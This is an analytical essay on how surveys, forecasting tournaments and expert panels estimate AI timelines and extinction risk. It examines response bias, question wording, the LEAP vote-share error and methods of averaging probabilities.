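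#### Grace's reply

Grace answered the charge in October 2025. She argued mainly that most people couldn't have chosen to take part because of their views on extinction, since they didn't know the survey would mention it. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Some recipients may have recognized her name or remembered an earlier survey, and the email linked to past results. But in 2022 she had sent invitations under several logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about extinction. The response rate didn't vary systematically with the logo, although she admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

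Few respondents left when they reached the alarming questions. Of the people who answered anything, 95% got to the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried respondents. The median answer on extinction would still be 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and the third mentioned extinction.

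Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. Campaigners and safety researchers are unlikely to describe themselves that way. Only 10% of all respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal".

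The 5% figure was not produced by skeptics quitting halfway or by a bloc of activists, because it is the same without them. At least one known bias may have made the sample slightly less worried than a representative one. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and their median on the extinction questions was 10%.

The reply does not establish what the other 85% think, because even respondents who had barely considered the subject were among the 15% who chose to take part. A researcher who finds all speculation about the future of AI a waste of time could delete even the vaguest invitation, and would probably have given a low number. Dietterich, for example, did not take part because of the questions. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, which is far too few to estimate anything, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences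 they expected from such research. She accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant people answer differently.

Her best evidence also has a drawback, because if the median barely changes without the people who have thought about the risk, it mostly reflects the answers of people who haven't. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. The survey can't show whether thinking about the risk makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. There is also some doubt whether an offhand "5%" means 5% or something much smaller.

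### Asking for the biggest worry

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which includes human extinction, accounted for 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues' sample is more exposed to non-response bias than ESPAI's. They emailed 99,516 authors, offered no payment, and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people whose answers went into the analysis. The fairest comparison is the share of invited people who finished, which was about 5% for this survey and 14% for ESPAI. Anyone who rejects ESPAI because of its response rate should therefore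 reject this survey too. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who replied are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues compare this with a survey of the British public in which 28% thought the risks were greater. Still, the respondents thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey.

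O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. Karanam, one of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". This goes further than the data allow, because the survey asked for one main worry and so can't show how many researchers are worried about extinction at all. A person who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and is already spreading lies online may well name the lies as their main worry. Karanam does add that the 3% leaves out a larger group who wrote about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The survey put those answers in a separate category, with 4.0%.

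The ESPAI respondents had much the same priorities when AI Impacts asked them to rate eleven possible problems over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion was next at 79%, followed by dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, at 73%. These ratings don't separate how likely a problem is from how bad it would be.

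Worry about extinction also depends on whether a person expects very capable AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype.

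## Forecasting panels, tournaments and self-selected groups

ESPAI respondents spend about 15 minutes on a questionnaire, never see one another's reasoning and will probably never hear whether they were right. Forecasting panels and tournaments require more of their participants. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a shift in its forecasts usually means that some of them changed their minds. In a tournament, participants also write down their reasons, read other people's and revise their numbers, and the organizers reward good forecasts. Few people have time for this, so these projects involve a few hundred participants at most. In groups that small, the results depend heavily on who takes part.

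### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had shown their accuracy in competitions held by the Good Judgment Project, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within two years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to bring together subject experts and skilled forecasters, offer them prizes, and let them converge on good forecasts.

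Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, they read another team's arguments before settling on their numbers. The organizers gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will answer. If the others are well informed and trying to be accurate, the truth should be a good guide to their answers. The method works less well when a minority is right, because someone who sees a danger that everyone else has missed must predict answers that overlook it in order to score well.

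The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and the tournament's results on single causes give these medians for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% (nuclear experts) |

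A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The AI figures cover only extinction, so they are not comparable with ESPAI's 5%, which also included permanent disempowerment.

The institute found that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The ratios between their estimates were similar, though. AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement about AI may come from a more general disagreement about how likely human extinction is.

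Estimates also varied enormously around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. In an experiment published with the tournament, members of the public gave far lower estimates when answering in odds, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

#### Why the two sides did not converge

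*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) had described this failure to persuade as the tournament's most puzzling scientific question, since participants exchanged millions of words and could earn money by persuading one another.

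Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. Discussion took place in written comment threads, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then. The same participant described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints are plausible, but they don't show that better discussion would have produced agreement.

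Drop-out may also have contributed, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were an unusual group to begin with, as 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure comes from people who study such dangers, agreed to spend months arguing about them, and in many cases belonged to a community that was already worried.

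In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 11 people who were skeptical of an AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about one, to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

In XPT, the forecasters most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so it could take a long time for events to show which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

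The institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think.

#### Dates for advanced AI

XPT participants also forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions competently in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports a superforecaster median of 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046 and a range from 2029 to 2100.

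Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to agreement on this question but increased disagreement among the AI experts. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while the experts' rose by 35%. With so few AI experts, one or two people could account for the rise.

The superforecasters' forecasts are not very consistent. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives about 42% for 2070. But in a follow-up survey without prizes or teams, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%.

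The follow-up survey used a demanding definition: AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, or an equally profound transformation. That could explain some of the difference, but not why only 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070 while 38% of them agreed, in the same survey, that it would arise within 50 years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute began LEAP in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts of the kind that policymakers might consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a U.S. intelligence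 research agency.

In the first three rounds, or waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their written reasons averaged 92 words. For many questions they gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, which makes it possible to separate two things that an average conceals: how unsure each expert is, and how much the experts disagree. Statisticians split the total variance of a pooled forecast like this:

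total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours that will involve AI. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 5², or 25. Each expert is 10 points from their joint average of 20%, so the variance between them is 10², or 100. Disagreement makes up 100 of the total 125, or 80%. Across the LEAP questions that allowed this calculation, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

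Most of the disagreement is within professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. Nearly all of them expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

#### A vote share reported as a probability

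An error in LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, affected its most quotable number. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could outdo any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The average for the slow scenario was 28%.

The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, illustrates the difference with an election, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% chance of winning.

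The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), shows how far the numbers can diverge. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She trusts the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it will choose "rapid" even if progress is not. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

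0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

So she would answer 36% while believing 23%. The calculation is the same if 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" in each case. Answering 36% then minimizes her expected squared error, which is the measure LEAP used to score this question. If LEAP had used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

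Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23%, the published figure, would give rapid progress a probability of only (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. Few experts are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. Some probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, as the superforecaster David Mathers said he had done. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

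By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct forecast of rapid progress could never be scored, but a forecast of the panel's vote can be. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that even someone who will insist on "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what other experts will say. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

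The defense of scoring is reasonable, and titotal accepts it. But readers can't tell from a single number both what a person expects from AI and how much that person trusts the panel. titotal proposes asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored. The other LEAP forecasts are mostly of measurable things, such as electricity use, and don't have this problem.

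#### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute again left it to the panel to judge whether AGI exists, but this time it asked for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

Without the "if", the experts' midpoint falls in the later 2050s, but that date is approximate because it comes from multiplying group medians. Three imaginary experts show how far off such a product can be:

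| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the overall probabilities the experts gave is 28.5%. With other numbers, the product could be too low instead.

In XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, but in LEAP they expect AGI three years sooner than the experts. They also expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The two projects used different experts and different definitions, so the reversal doesn't by itself show that superforecasters changed their minds. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,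 argues that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. If that is right, superforecasters did have reason to change their minds.

A question that the institute repeated after nine months gives better evidence that people changed their minds. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

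Most participants (74%) moved no more than one level from their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

#### The panel on catastrophes

In the next wave, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts without either assumption, along with the answers four leading AI models gave to a similar question in September.

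| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute says rapid progress would increase risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Experts who disagree about the overall danger could therefore agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be and disagree only about whether it will happen.

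The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, compared with 20% for the XPT experts and 9% for the XPT superforecasters. The two studies defined a catastrophe in almost the same way. AI advanced a great deal in the four years between the two sets of forecasts, so events in that period don't easily explain the LEAP experts' lower figure. The difference is more likely due to recruitment, since XPT sought people who specialize in catastrophes, while LEAP sought prominent people in AI, economics and policy.

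The AI models' forecasts are higher than the experts' at every date. The institute takes them seriously because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that benchmark can't include catastrophes by 2100, so the models' ability on long-term questions is unknown despite their record on short-term ones, as it is for human superforecasters. The models' forecasts also differ from one another. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

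All three groups thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered possible benefits and included no new date for AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected U.S. life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid AI progress and 85 after slow progress, compared with 79 in 2023.

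### Forecasting sites and self-selected groups

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its users are people who enjoy forecasting and have chosen which questions to answer. Their forecasts change continually, so each one needs a date. On October 31, 2022, when XPT closed, Metaculus users gave even odds of a weak form of AGI by 2028 and of a stricter form by 2040. Hadshar judges XPT's four-part test to be harder than the weak version and easier than the strict one, which included some of the XPT test's requirements and added others. The XPT superforecasters nevertheless gave 2060 as the date for their test, 20 years after the later Metaculus date.

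Bouchard notes that by December 2025, Metaculus users expected a reliable, general-purpose household robot in mid-2032. In LEAP's *slow* scenario, household robots were already making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, though slowly and with occasional human help. Bouchard argues that the lowest option should have been less ambitious.

In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety, which defines AGI by a conversation test, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. Three months earlier, the XPT superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The difference between these events seems too small to explain a thirtyfold gap. Both groups had good short-term forecasting records, so choosing forecasters by their record does not by itself produce agreement about AI.

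#### A lecture audience

A survey from Harvard University shows the effect of selection most clearly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a March 2026 talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin, a physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in the survey both before and after.

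Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 40–60%. The median among AI researchers was 5% on a question that began with the same words. Kestin and Soares also told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and had them choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank. Both changes may have raised the answers, as may the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already.

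A second question allows a cleaner comparison because the wording was identical. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of U.S. voters in a 2023 poll.

The event had a much smaller effect than the choice of audience. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% over roughly an hour. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. XPT participants, most of whom arrived with settled views or long practice in forecasting, hardly changed their estimates in four months. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, though attendees who had just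 listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him.

#### Leaders in AI safety and company staff

In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them allowed the organizers to publish their answers. The middle half of their median dates for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. Among AI researchers in ESPAI 2023, the middle half of the median dates for full automation of tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The safety leaders answered two years later and about an easier target, but much of the difference in spread probably comes from the group itself, whose members read the same arguments and often know one another.

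The range of 2032 to 2037 describes how much the respondents' middle guesses differ. Each respondent could still be very unsure, even though those guesses are close together. Early in 2026 two members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting AI to advance very quickly, published their own ranges for the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

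People who work at AI companies are selected in another way, since many took the job because they expected AI to matter. Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of U.S. adults.

Staff see unreleased models, so they may know better what is coming. They also have careers, colleagues and often money tied to the company's success. The survey can't separate these influences. Staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, so most of the gap between them concerns how fast it will improve.

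### Individual forecasts

News reports often quote a single well-known researcher, whose view may be better informed than a survey median but represents nobody else. Two statements from November 2026 show how widely such researchers can disagree. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel). His median date for full automation was 2040.

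Christiano was talking about AI seizing control and Erdil about what AI will be able to do, so their statements don't directly contradict each other. If a takeover would require AI better than any human expert, and if only an intelligence explosion could produce such AI by 2029, then someone with Erdil's forecast could put the risk of a takeover by that date at no more than 20%. Christiano attached no number to "high", so we can't tell whether he would call that risk high.

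## How wording and averaging change the answer

Surveys that disagree usually differ in both their respondents and their questions, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement. If one survey randomly splits its sample in half and gives each half a different wording, any large difference between the halves' answers must come from the wording.

Wording affected forecasts of the date of human-level AI more than where respondents had studied, and more than the eventful year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It had less effect on another question. In 2023, half of the ESPAI respondents who rated the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example of it, about bias in AI models, and Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the halves.

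### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The 2023 ESPAI asked half its respondents for the years by which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by fixed years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between these because AI Impacts pooled the two groups, which were almost equal in size (875 and 837 people). A different split would have changed the published date even if every respondent's opinion had stayed the same.

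These dates depend on fitted curves, but the raw answers show the same pattern. Adamczewski lists the medians. In the fixed-probabilities half they were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Joining those points with straight lines gives figures to set beside the other half's answers:

| Period | Chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities | Chance of HLMI, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
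| 10 years | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | about 77% | 50% |

The effect also appears for single occupations. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043. In the other format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

Nobody has established the cause. Asking for the year of a 90% chance may encourage people to assume that HLMI will arrive at some definite time. A doubter can easily type 5% next to "20 years", but when asked for a year has to write "never" or an enormous number. Another possibility is that unsure people in the fixed-years half typed 50% because they had no better answer. That might have lowered the answers for 40 years, but it would have raised the answers for 10 and 20 years or left them unchanged, so it can't explain why those were lower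 too.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the formats using simulated data and the forecasts of 1,147 people who took five surveys. Fixed-probabilities questions more reliably distinguished good forecasters from bad ones. That could help organizers choose forecasters for a tournament, but it doesn't show that the dates are accurate, because a question can rank people reliably even if all of their dates are ten years too early.

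### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, the midpoint for FAOL fell 69 years after the midpoint for HLMI. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they suggest some possible explanations, and the published data allow a rough test of several.

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting is not its main cause. In the fixed-probabilities answers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of FAOL within 70. In the fixed-years answers, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

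Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a respondent who expects a world war or a ban on AI could give FAOL a later date without contradiction. But on average, the fixed-years respondents gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 25% chance within 50. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, they would need to think that disruption had roughly a 55% chance of preventing full automation for half a century (1 − 25/55). Some researchers may believe this, but it would be a surprising view for the average one.

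A more promising explanation is that the FAOL questions made people think about particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, before giving a date. When respondents named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated, their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice obstacles they would miss when reading the phrase "every task".

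The survey's other forecasts fit this explanation. In the combined results, surgeons and AI researchers become automatable after HLMI arrives, although HLMI by definition includes everything they do. The same is true of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which AI Impacts asked about as a task, not an occupation. It is inconsistent to forecast an earlier date for every task than for one of those tasks. So the HLMI answers look too early compared with the respondents' more specific forecasts, and the FAOL answers do not. This undermines the common habit of treating 2047 as the survey's real answer and 2116 as an oddity, though it doesn't make 2116 a good forecast, since the specific forecasts could themselves be too late.

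Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines are already doing the work. The questions differ in several ways, so the survey can't separate this effect from the effect of picturing particular jobs. An experiment could separate the two by asking a random half of respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

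### A percentage or "1 in X"

The largest wording effect in this literature concerns extinction. Alongside XPT, Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

A follow-up survey drew on the same sample but worded the question differently. Participants read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes U.S. president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, for extinction from any cause and by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, for extinction caused by AI.

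This comparison is harder to interpret than ESPAI's because both the examples and the form of the answer changed at once. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament suggested separating their effects by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others a list of fairly common events as odds.

The figure of 1 in 15 million isn't a reliable measure of what the graduates really thought either. Reading about lightning deaths and future presidents may have led them to place extinction at the rare end of the list, just as being asked for a percentage may lead people to answer between 1% and 10%. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear war alone was 0.074%, about 11,000 times the graduates' figure for all causes together.

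#### Would it happen to researchers?

If AI researchers were equally suggestible, ESPAI's 5% would mean very little. Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem, though some of her reasons are stronger than others.

She points out that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument against simple rounding as the explanation. But the typical graduate answered 5%, and the typical answer from the same sample was later 1 in 15 million. Most of these people probably had no exact figure in mind and made one up using the scale in front of them, and researchers might do that too.

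Grace also asks whether, if 5% stands for less than 1%, 10% stands for less than 2%, and what 50% would then stand for. Nearly half of the ESPAI respondents gave 10% or more when asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, and it would be strange if all of those answers were confused attempts at a minuscule number. This is her best argument, but a format that pushes everyone's answers upward would push up the high ones too.

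She next argues that people who have thought about the subject should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because worried people may think about the risk more and because the table that Grace and colleagues give on the point seems to contain a mistake. It shows 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The same appendix puts that group's median at 5%, so at least half of them must have answered 5% or less. The 71% was probably meant for extremely good outcomes, and the 41% listed there for extremely bad ones. If so, the difference between those who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought little is small, at 41% against 34%.

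Finally, Grace rightly notes that she knows of only one study that has observed the effect, and that even a solid effect would not show which format gives better answers. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, replying in a personal capacity to comments on the institute's announcement, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but training does not fully protect people, since even professors of mathematics and statistics have overestimated low probabilities in experiments.

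Even a smaller effect could matter a great deal, since if the "1 in X" format lowered researchers' answers only a hundredfold, 5% would become 0.05%. AI Impacts could measure this by giving that format to a random half of its next sample. The institute's staff member said low-probability forecasting had been studied very little and mentioned a project to remedy that, but no replication of the experiment, with experts or anyone else, appears to have been published. One idea for better questions is to ask people to compare the uncertain event with events of known frequency, for example by asking whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than drawing a particular card from a deck, though the answers would still depend on which events the pollster picks.

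### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

People tend to answer with a few round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, so a median either stays the same or jumps from one to another. The medians of 5% and 10% on ESPAI's extinction questions, for example, are adjacent round numbers. Rounding also makes a median look more precise than it is, because new samples from the same population will keep producing the same round number.

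Rounding can hide enormous differences between very low estimates. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% would be better written as tiny fractions of a percent. She notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. It matters a lot, though, to anyone who wants to know whether a particular skeptic's estimate is 1% or one in a million.

Surveys that ask people for a probability often get a surplus of 50% answers. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many respondents use "fifty-fifty" to mean "it might happen or it might not" or "I have no idea", rather than a probability of one half. A person who has no idea whether a volcano will erupt next year doesn't think an eruption is as likely as a coin landing heads, and wouldn't bet as if it were.

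A few such answers can distort a mean badly. Suppose that 90 people give an average of 5%, and ten others type 50% because they don't know. The mean is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The ten have nearly doubled the result without expressing any view about the risk. The median would hardly move.

The way a survey collects probabilities affects how often people answer 50%. Respondents who mark a point on a line from 0% to 100% give fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than those who fill in a blank, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers. A line that enlarges when clicked has the same effect and lets people mark small probabilities more precisely. Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how 1,202 people understood verbal, numerical and combined statements of probability, and found a smaller excess of 50% answers when the statements included numbers than when they used only words.

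ESPAI respondents typed their probabilities into blank fields, the format most prone to such answers. They are better with numbers than the average person, which should help, but some still seem to have misread questions. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 67 people who seemed to think that their probabilities for three dates should add up to 100%. On a question about what had driven past progress in AI, they found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that respondents had misunderstood it.

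### Averaging five answers

Suppose five people estimate the probability of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The common methods for combining these into one number give results that differ by more than a factor of ten.

The median is 1%. The mean is much higher:

(0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 5 + 50) / 5 ≈ 11.2%

The geometric mean of odds, a less familiar average, first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 1% becomes about 0.0101. It then multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root, which gives about 0.0088. Converting back with odds/(1 + odds) gives a probability of about 0.9%.

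Changing one answer at a time shows what each method is sensitive to:

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| 50% becomes 99% | 1% | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| 1% becomes 3% | 3% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 11.2% | 0.35% |
| 0.01% becomes 0% | 1% | 11.2% | 0% |

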